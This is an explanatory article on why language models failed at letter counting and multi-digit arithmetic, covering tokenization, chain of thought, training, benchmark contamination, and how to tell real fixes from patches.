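# AI weaknesses that collapsed quickly once developers targeted them

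## How language models read text, compute answers and are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Their abilities have grown very unevenly. In 2024 leading models still miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a failure that Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes in the past tense. By July 2026 models from two Chinese companies had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school-age mathematicians, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Yet the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) read only 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly on the ClockBench test. A ten-year-old would find counting letters and reading clocks easy but olympiad problems hopeless, so difficulty for humans does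 not explain which failures went away. A better explanation has to start from what a model receives as input, how it computes an answer, and which parts of that process developers can change.

### What a tokenizer does to words and numbers

A separate program called a tokenizer cuts text into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The language model receives these numbers instead of letters. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word or a whole word, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives an average of about four characters per token in English.

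A program builds the vocabulary, usually by byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. The program starts with single characters (in practice, single bytes). It counts which two neighbouring symbols occur together most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, adds it to the vocabulary and counts again. After tens of thousands of merges, most common words are single tokens, while rare words remain split into several tokens. The developer then freezes the list of merges. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from characters again and applies the merges in the same order. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

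*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer turns `.DefaultCellStyle`, a seventeen-character name used in code for formatting tables, into a single token with the ID 98518. Without the last two letters, `.DefaultCellSty` becomes four tokens, with the IDs 13678, 3683, 626 and 88. The two strings share their first fifteen characters, but a reader couldn't tell that from the IDs alone.

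The ID is a row number in a large table. Each row holds a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding, which training adjusts until tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. The network therefore receives `.DefaultCellStyle` as one list of numbers, without its letters. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked GPT-4 how many l's the name contains, the answer was three. The correct count is four, with one in "Default", two in "Cell" and one in "Style".

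Language models learn something about spelling because their training text is full of indirect evidence, such as misspellings and words that somebody has spelled out. Researchers test for this knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, such as l. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, take it as established that models pick up some of this information, and use probes on models trained on altered text to find out where it comes from. A model therefore has to recall a word's spelling from memory, roughly as a person does after hearing the word spoken aloud.

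Tokenization also obscures the values of numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers from left to right, so 8314472 becomes 831, 447 and 2 (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Each chunk has its own ID, which is not its numerical value. In GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, a lone 2 has the ID 17 and a lone 4 has the ID 19 (Sanders, 2022, *How to count tokens with tiktoken*).

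The loss of place value is a bigger problem. In 8314472, the chunk 831 stands for 8,310,000. If a zero is added to the end of the number, the first chunk is still 831, with the same ID, but it now stands for 83,100,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in the same way. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model, points out that a digit's place, counted from the right, then depends on the length of the whole number, which makes the place much harder to learn.

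Someone adding 96235 to 8314472 on paper lines the numbers up from the right. The tokenizer splits them from the left, cutting 96235 into 962 and 35, and 8314472 into 831, 447 and 2, so the first chunk of one number counts hundreds and the first chunk of the other counts ten-thousands. With commas, as 96,235 and 8,314,472, both numbers are split at the thousands and the chunks can be added directly: 235 and 472 make 707, 96 and 314 make 410, and the sum is 8,410,707. Singh and Strouse found that writing the numbers with commas clearly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had not changed, so some of their errors must have come from how the numbers were split.

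### Answering at once and answering in steps

After tokenization, the network sends the embeddings through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list of numbers with information from other tokens in the text. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Each run through the layers, called a pass, yields one token. The surrounding software adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

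If a model answers the question about `.DefaultCellStyle` immediately, it must compute the number in a single pass through its layers. During that pass it has to retrieve the spelling of token 98518, pick out the l's and count them, without writing down any intermediate steps. The number of layers is the same for a hard question as for an easy one.

A chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, gets around this limit because every written token becomes input for the passes that follow. Karpathy tried this with the same string. GPT-4 produced a jumble when told to reverse `.DefaultCellStyle` directly, but got both steps right when told to print every character separated by spaces and then reverse that list. A letter between spaces is its own token, so in the second step the model had the individual letters as input. This is one string and one model,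 which is too little to establish a general law. But GPT-4 wrote out all seventeen characters correctly, so the spelling was stored somewhere in the model, and GPT-4 had failed to use it in the direct attempt.

GPT-4 took the longer route because Karpathy told it to. A reasoning model does so without being told, because its developers have trained it, mostly by reinforcement learning (explained below), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its reasoning budget is the number of tokens it may use for this. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models of that year on calculations with numbers of up to fifteen significant digits. All eight did well on addition. On multiplication and division, the models that wrote little or no reasoning did very poorly, and those that did better used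 between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A model's test results on multiplication may therefore depend on its reasoning budget.

### Training, tools and instructions

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

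L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model may use, and Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum grows when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. For `.DefaultCellStyle`, the model learns which code tends to come before and after the name. Hardly any text depends on how many l's the name has, so pretraining does little to teach the model that number.

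Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, typically questions paired with good answers. To fix a model's letter counting, a developer could assemble thousands of words, each with its spelling written out and its letters counted. The examples may also include whole chains of thought written by a stronger model. According to van Duijn and colleagues, pretraining a large commercial model can take months, while fine-tuning for a new task typically takes minutes to hours. That difference alone makes fine-tuning an obvious first thing to try when an embarrassing failure becomes public.

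In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from answers the developer supplies. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the goal is politeness or helpfulness, the score often comes from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. If the task is to count the l's in `.DefaultCellStyle`, the program counts them itself, then gives 1 to every attempt that ends in "four" and 0 to the rest. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, and the same few lines of code can write and grade a million similar questions. But the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful counting.

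Developers can also have the model use a tool to do the counting. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as further tokens. The most common tool for this kind of work is a code interpreter, which runs short programs. The line of Python `".DefaultCellStyle".count("l")` returns 4 every time. When Karpathy asked GPT-4 for the reversed string, it tried to use its interpreter, and he had to forbid this to see what the model could do alone. A tool does the calculation reliably, but the model still has to call it when needed and write the request correctly.

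Tools make a model's weaknesses harder to study, because when a chatbot multiplies two numbers correctly, the answer may have come from the network or from a calculator it used. Kreitner and colleagues told the companies' closed models not to use calculators and saw no sign that they did, but could not rule it out, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

The easiest change is to the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. The model receives it as tokens, like all other text. A sample in Sanders casts the model as an assistant that "translates corporate jargon into plain English". A developer worried about letter counting could add a line telling the model to spell out any word before counting its letters. This takes a minute and doesn't change the weights, so the failure may well return wherever the model runs without that line.

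### Benchmarks and contamination

Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method, to test whether these repairs worked. Some of the questions are flawed. Stanford HAI cites a review that judged 2% of questions invalid in the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 42% in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. When a model falls a few points short of a perfect score, the cause may therefore be flawed questions more than the model's own mistakes.

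Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and it raises scores. The reason for keeping test data out of training is older than language models. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a network trained on all the available data could have memorised it, and that a perfect score on old data does not guarantee anything about new data. The `.DefaultCellStyle` question may now be contaminated, because Karpathy's lesson is on the web with the correct answer, and a later model may have trained on it. If such a model answers "four", the sensible next step is to ask about a string that nobody has discussed in public. ClockBench's makers had the same worry. They keep the full set of clocks private and publish only a smaller sample, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

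A test score can be distorted even when the questions stay secret and never enter the training data. Hanada warns against the common mistake of trying several versions of a network and keeping the one with the best test score. The choice then fits the test, and the score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data. A developer makes this mistake by comparing ten versions of a model on the same two hundred letter-counting questions and releasing the one that scores best.

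## What counts as a weakness, as targeting and as a collapse

People usually describe a model's weakness in a few words, such as "it can't multiply". That claim can't be tested because it doesn't specify which numbers are meant, whether the model may use a calculator or write out its steps, or how many mistakes are too many. An exact description specifies a family of tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and the reliability it fails to reach.

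Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, specified all of these for multiplication. The model was the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no tools and an instruction to answer with only the integer, and every answer had to be correct. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer to all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. Sato calls 126 the model's zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which it makes no mistakes. The horizon can change with the wording of the question. For Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings of the same multiplication task, so the conditions should include the exact instruction, along with tools, reasoning budget and input length.

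Whether a model has a weakness can depend on how reliable it needs to be. Two larger Qwen2.5 models each got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, which is enough for a user who needs 95% accuracy but not for one who needs 99%.

In practice, researchers have often stopped using a benchmark once scores level off at 90 to 95%, because they attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They removed or corrected the faulty questions in samples from fifteen such benchmarks and found that real failures remained. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Such a narrow set of tasks barely affects a benchmark's total score, so a severe weakness can go unnoticed.

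### Evidence of targeting

Targeting is deliberate work by a developer on a known weakness, through data, training, the tokenizer, instructions or tools. Improved scores can't serve as evidence of targeting, because it would be circular to infer targeting from a falling error rate and then cite the same fall to show that targeting works. Better evidence is a public statement of the aim, a benchmark the developer adopts as a goal, training data built for the task, or a line added to a system prompt, such as the one on counting that Anthropic once gave Claude.

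The Allen Institute for AI documented its targeting in unusual detail in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on its open model OLMo 2. Early versions struggled with mathematics, so the team aimed to raise the score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, in the training stage after pretraining. The data for this stage included a collection of 28 million tokens that the team built, "designed specifically to improve performance on GSM8K". It contains arithmetic drills such as "77 * 14 = 1078" and 7,924 GSM8K training problems with the numbers changed. The seven-billion-weight version's score rose from 24.1% to 67.5% during this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the successor model, describes a search for datasets that give "targeted boosts" and a procedure for keeping test questions out of them.

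The OLMo 2 team also ran comparisons that help separate targeting from general improvement. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, the model scored 28.5% before the extra stage. It scored between 24.5% and 30.5% with each of four training mixes that contained little mathematics, and 52% with a mix that contained substantial mathematics. But it also reached 46% with a mix that had general questions and answers and no source devoted to mathematics. Much of the gain therefore did not require targeting school mathematics.

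Some researchers would call the altered GSM8K problems contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if its training included questions of the same kind as the test's, even when the developer did this on purpose. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test's own questions from practice on the same kind of task, which they regard as legitimate or at least unavoidable. Their distinction is more useful here because practice on a kind of question should help a model with new questions of that kind, whereas memorising answers should not.

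Few developers publish as much as the Allen Institute does, so for most commercial models outsiders have to infer whether the developer targeted a weakness. This is a serious objection to any account of targeting. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although the index also changed its criteria and added companies.

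Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a way to do this from the models themselves. They compared 56 models that had been through pretraining only. Those from after November 2023 scored 19 percentage points higher on GSM8K than older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. When every model was then fine-tuned on the same school mathematics, the gap shrank to half a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fine-tuning improved the older models a great deal but the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had such training.

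*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuned versions of a Qwen mathematics model. These versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but the lead almost disappeared after a step that made the models equally familiar with the task. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept their lead, so their training had added more than familiarity.

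This kind of inference requires access to a model's weights, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide for their leading models. For those models, the evidence is mostly public statements, published prompts and the benchmarks that companies feature at a release. It can show that a developer was working on a weakness by a certain date, but it seldom shows when the work began or how much effort went into it. The objection therefore weakens claims about speed more than the claim that targeting took place.

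### Measuring a collapse

A collapse is the removal of most of a weakness's errors, on fresh items, within about two years of targeting. The measure is

share of errors removed = 1 − (error after / error before)

Take an invented case, in which models fail to reverse ten-letter words:

| Date (invented) | Event | Error on fresh words (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Researchers document the failure | 80% |
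| January 2024 | A developer starts training on word reversal | 40% |
| January 2025 | The developer releases the new model | 8% |

The models' error rate fell from 80% to 8% in the 36 months after the weakness was documented, a 90% reduction (1 − 8/80). Over the last 12 of those months, after targeting began, it fell from 40% to 8%, an 80% reduction (1 − 8/40). The time since documentation measures how long a known failure lasted, and the time since targeting measures how quickly it declined once somebody worked on it. Combining the 80% error rate of 2022 with the 12 months of targeting would credit the developer with improvements that came before the work started.

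The share of errors removed is a better measure than percentage points for comparing weaknesses of different sizes. A fall in the error rate from 40% to 8% is 32 points and a fall from 5% to 1% is four, but both cut the mistakes a user sees by 80%.

Faulty questions can make a collapse in errors look smaller than it is. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty, far below the 42% in the review that Stanford HAI cites, so reviewers evidently disagree about what counts as a fault. If 5 questions in 100 are faulty and models are always marked wrong on them, a model whose real errors fall from 5 to 1 will have its measured errors fall from 10 to 6. That is a 40% drop, although its real errors fell by 80%.

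According to its published scores, OLMo 2's error rate on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 32.5% in a single stage of training, a reduction of 57%. But GSM8K is an old public test, so this drop alone can't establish a collapse.

The "strawberry" question shows that the time from documentation to repair can be easier to establish than the time from targeting to repair. A complaint about it was on OpenAI's user forum by 19 June 2024, when w_c_online (2024) replied, in *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, that one added line fixed it. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was still answering "two" in December 2025. OpenAI announced success on 28 April 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026). The repair therefore took at least 22 months from documentation, but nobody outside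 OpenAI can say how long it took from targeting. An outsider who starts counting at the first public sign of work will probably start too late and underestimate how long the repair took.

Studies of benchmarks usually measure time from release, which is closer to documentation than to targeting. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, meaning that the best models had become hard to tell apart. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a trend too weak to be statistically significant. Their index is

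S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which they class as high saturation. But five models that all scored 30% would also produce a high index. Saturation therefore doesn't tell anyone what share of the errors has gone.

### Look-alikes and how to detect them

The same rise in a published score can also come from a patch, contamination, a tool that does the task instead of the model, or untargeted improvement from scale.

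A patch corrects the known examples of a weakness but leaves similar cases failing. (*2 OLMo 2 Furious* uses "patching" more broadly, for adding data to strengthen any particular ability.) The "strawberry" fix that OpenAI announced is a clear case. TechRadar's editor tried GPT-5.5 the same day and got the right answer for "strawberry", then "two" for "cranberry", which has three r's. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that the chatbot repeatedly answered "one". Both outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answers. They had no direct evidence of that, but the fix counts as a patch however OpenAI made it, because the chatbot still failed on a similar word.

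Altered versions of a famous example are the quickest way to check for a patch, and they also detect contamination. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on look-alikes whose straightforward answer is correct. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. The models had clearly seen many of the riddles before. Given the first 40% of a riddle's text, some could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that recalled more also solved more. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found near-perfect accuracy on 25 well-known logic puzzles and much worse results on 149 altered versions.

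A failure on an altered version still doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles rewritten so that the answer became trivial. Models often failed these, but every model did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle was causing errors. Testers therefore also need new problems that don't resemble famous ones.

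*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) made this check for GSM8K with a newly written set of similar problems, GSM1k. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The leading models' progress on school mathematics was therefore mostly real, though contamination had inflated other models' scores.

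For many simple tasks, a program can write the fresh items. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such programs, including one that asks for words spelled backwards. Developers can train on the same programs, so a good score may show only that the model has practised this exact format. But the programs also have difficulty settings, so testers can check the model on longer or harder inputs. Between the easy and hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 33.8% on graph problems and 71.9% on code. Letter counting shows the same effect. In Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, ChatGPT-4o counted correctly for "strawberry" but miscounted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence.

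A tester has to switch tools off to find out whether a tool is doing the task instead of the model. Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have no zero-error horizon for multiplication. Such a system works for its user, which is enough for many purposes. But the model may skip the calculator on a problem that looks easy and get it wrong, so its error rate without tools is still worth knowing.

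The last check is whether the model still succeeds with a small reasoning budget. A model that needs thousands of tokens for one calculation, as some that Kreitner and colleagues tested do, may fail when an application allows only fifty. The weakness has still disappeared under one set of conditions but persists under another, and a fair description includes both.

None of these checks can identify improvement that came from scale rather than targeting, because the model really has become better at the task and only the cause differs. Evidence about the cause has to come from comparisons such as the OLMo 2 training mixes, or from the equal fine-tuning that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

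### The checks applied to "strawberrry"

In 2025 a user of Google's developer forum complained, in a thread called *How many rs in strawberrry*, that all Gemini 2.0 models answered "three" for this misspelling, which has four r's. A second user tried four of the models and got the same answer. "Three" is correct for "strawberry", so the misspelling works as an altered version of the original question. Google's previous generation had failed even on the normal spelling. In *Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B is… questionably stupid + 1.5 is worse*, Hat got "two" from both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

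The models may have reproduced a memorised answer to a famous question, whether from a patch or from contamination. Or they may have treated the extra r as a typing error, since Gemini 2.0 Pro's reply was about "strawberry", spelled normally. Testing other misspelled words would help to decide between these explanations. A model that corrects typing errors should miscount those words too, while a model with a memorised answer should fail mainly on words close to "strawberry". Nobody in the thread tested enough of these words to give an error rate, and nobody tried much longer inputs.

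In the same thread, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, wrote out the letters one by one but dropped an r, then correctly counted three in its misspelled list. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, listed all eleven letters and correctly answered "four", while GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering, said "three". Writing out the letters therefore led only one of the two reasoning models to the right answer. One user recommended turning on code execution to get the right answer every time, and another called that cheating. Both had a point, since the first wanted a correct count and the second wanted to know what the model could do alone.

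Someone replied in the thread that the 05-06 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had improvements that should fix the problem. If the reply came from Google, it is some evidence of targeting because it states an aim. But it doesn't specify what Google changed, and nobody in the thread reported a retest. The misspelling may no longer be much use for a retest. In an undated shared chat, Kimi's *Strawberrry R Count*, the Chinese chatbot Kimi counts four r's and calls the question a "classic trick question".

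## Multi-digit arithmetic

Researchers have been able to test multi-digit arithmetic with new problems since the first large language models, because there are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers and a program can check any answer. Arithmetic questions therefore stay useful as tests, whereas the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" may have become too familiar.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model on addition after giving it a few solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got every two-digit sum right, but only 80% of three-digit sums, about 25% of four-digit sums and 9 to 10% of five-digit sums. Column addition works the same way for numbers of any length, so the steep drop suggests that GPT-3 had not learned a general method. It was worse at multiplication. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that it got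 29.2% of two-digit products right.

GPT-4 was still poor at multiplication in 2023. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured its accuracy at 59% on products of two three-digit numbers, against 55% for the ChatGPT of the time. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) found that, without written steps, GPT-4 got 4% of answers right with four-digit numbers and none with five-digit numbers.

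To test whether GPT-3 only lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. The model became nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Small networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have memorised their training examples, so the team kept training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, but accuracy on larger numbers did not improve.

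Dziri and colleagues also found that the models had learned shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends mostly on their first digits. A model can often get the first and last digits right without multiplying properly, so its wrong answers look plausible.

### Where the errors come from

GPT-3's tokenizer treated numbers like any other text, so a string of digits had its own token only if it was common enough in the text sample used to build the vocabulary. As Singh and Strouse point out, 710 may get a token while 711 does not. Two four-digit numbers could therefore split in different places, and GPT-3 had to learn to add many combinations of chunks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consistently split numbers into three-digit chunks, but the chunks of two different numbers still may not line up.

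Singh and Strouse found a specific pattern of addition errors in GPT-3.5 linked to how it splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits. When the answer had one digit more than either number being added, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of problems. In these problems, the answer's chunks cover different place values from those of the numbers being added. For example, in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first number is split into 830, 208 and 0, while the answer is split into 118, 315 and 36. In wrong answers of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth, which starts the second chunk, was always wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, the model got about 94% right. The number of carries made no clear difference, although carries make addition harder for people.

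Even when the chunks are perfectly aligned, a model writes the highest digit of the answer first, though that digit can depend on carries that start at the lowest. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44444 + 55556 is 100000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked inside a small open model, Qwen3-4B, while it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they compared the network's internal state with a quantity they call the carry potential:

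Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

Here t₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, t₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column has Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and receives a carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the network uses a slightly noisy estimate of Φ. A little noise doesn't affect the digit when Φ is 1.51, but it can push 0.99 above 1 or 1.01 below it, making the digit one too high or one too low. As expected from this explanation, the model's errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number.

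Multiplication adds a further difficulty, because the network also has to find and keep many partial products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule for each digit. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ … be the digits of one number from the units upwards, and b₀, b₁, b₂ … those of the other. Then

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

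rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

where cₖ is the digit of the answer at place k, rₖ is the carry it passes on, and the first column receives no carry. "Mod 10" keeps the last digit of a number, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

The product 127 × 82, on which GPT-5.2 failed in Sato's test, works out as follows:

| Place | Digit products | With incoming carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
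| Units | 7×2 = 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 2×2 = 60 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 2×8 + 1×2 = 18 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Thousands | 1×8 = 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 10,414. GPT-5.2 answered 10,314, which is wrong only in the hundreds digit. That digit depends on five of the six digit products, whereas the units digit depends on one.

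A model that groups digits in threes from the left has to begin its answer with the token 104. If it answers directly, it must compute all the necessary products and carries in a single pass, with nowhere to write down the 14, the 61 or the 24. The work also grows quickly, since multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, confirmed that accuracy depends on this workload. They scored each problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, which gives 25 for 127 × 82 but only 12 for 400 × 300, because zeros create little work. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose and was often close to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. They presented the same problems as text, images and audio.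 In separate checks, the models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most errors came from the calculation.

The noise account of addition does not seem to explain errors in multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit products, and it predicted them worse than a constant error rate would have. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Similar models from Meta and Google did not show the even-odd pattern, so it may be specific to Qwen.

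### Regrouping and renumbering the digits

The easiest fix is to write numbers with commas, so that their groups of digits line up. On sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%, removing more than 90% of each model's errors. Singh and Strouse tested whether the improvement came from the models' familiarity with commas, and got similar results with dollar signs and hash marks. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, so the extra tokens did not cause the improvement either. The models also did nearly as well when they received plain numbers and rewrote them with separators before adding.

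Many developers went further and gave each digit its own token, as Google did for PaLM and Meta did for the first two generations of Llama. Kreitner and colleagues tested this choice on small models trained from scratch on a mixture of number tasks and text. The model with single-digit tokens got 78.4% of multiplications right, while the one with ordinary multi-digit chunks got 29.0%. The gap was much smaller on addition, at 96.2% against 92.6%.

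Single-digit tokens alone do not make a model reliable at multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses them, solved only 20.6% of Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication problems with almost no reasoning, not much more than the 14.2% solved by GPT-5, which uses three-digit tokens. Splitting numbers into single digits removes one source of error, but a model that answers directly still has to keep track of all the partial products at once.

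A second problem with long numbers is that the network can lose track of each digit's position within the number. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, need an added signal for each token's position, which normally reflects its place in the whole text. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, added a signal that counts from the start of each number. They wrote numbers with the units first, so all units digits shared one position signal, all tens digits the next, and so on. The network could then line up digits of the same place value.

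A network trained on 20-digit numbers has never received the signal for a 57th digit. To fix this, McLeish and colleagues started numbering the digits at a random value between 1 and 100 during training, so the network learned to use high positions even with short numbers. After one day of training on a single graphics card, with numbers of up to 20 digits, their models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Earlier methods had worked only on numbers up to about two and a half times as long as those in training.

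This fix was much more general than extra practice, which had not enabled GPT-3 to solve problems larger than those it had seen. But McLeish and colleagues trained these networks from scratch for arithmetic, with the digits reversed. Their results do not establish that the method would work as well in a chatbot, which also has to handle dates, prices and telephone numbers with digits in the ordinary order.

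### Written steps and implicit steps

A chain of thought lets a model write down its partial products. In tests by Deng and colleagues, writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy from 4% to 77% on four-digit multiplication and from 0% to 44% on five-digit. With seven digits, accuracy reached only 3%, because every written step is a small calculation that can go wrong. Dziri and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-3 on fully worked solutions, but it still failed on problems larger than its training examples.

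Reasoning models extended the reach of written steps a great deal. Kreitner and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals, and counted an answer as correct only if all the digits they checked were right:

| Task | Correct, minimal reasoning | Tokens per problem | Correct, maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem |
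|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |

The higher setting removed 97% of GPT-5's multiplication errors but used about 400 times as many tokens. A long chain of thought doesn't guarantee success, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 11,901 tokens per multiplication at its highest setting and got 42.2% right, while OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B used 1,820 and got 87.2% right. Accuracy evidently depends more on how well a model has learned to carry out and check its steps than on how many it writes.

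Implicit chain of thought trains a model on written steps but has it answer directly afterwards, which aims to keep the accuracy of written steps without the extra computation. In the first version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), one network learned to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%.

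Deng and colleagues later found a simpler method. They first train a model to write out every partial product. For 12 × 34, with all digits reversed, the steps are 84 + 063 (48 and 360) and the answer is 804 (408). Then they delete the steps one token at a time, starting with the first, and continue training after each deletion until only the question and answer are left. At each stage, the model must do a little more of the calculation internally.

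With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The same model trained directly on questions and answers got 29% of four-digit problems right and 1% of five-digit ones. The implicit version was also 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. However, GPT-2 Small still had to write some of the steps for eleven-digit numbers. The method was also less accurate on school word problems, where Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 51% with implicit steps and 68% with written ones.

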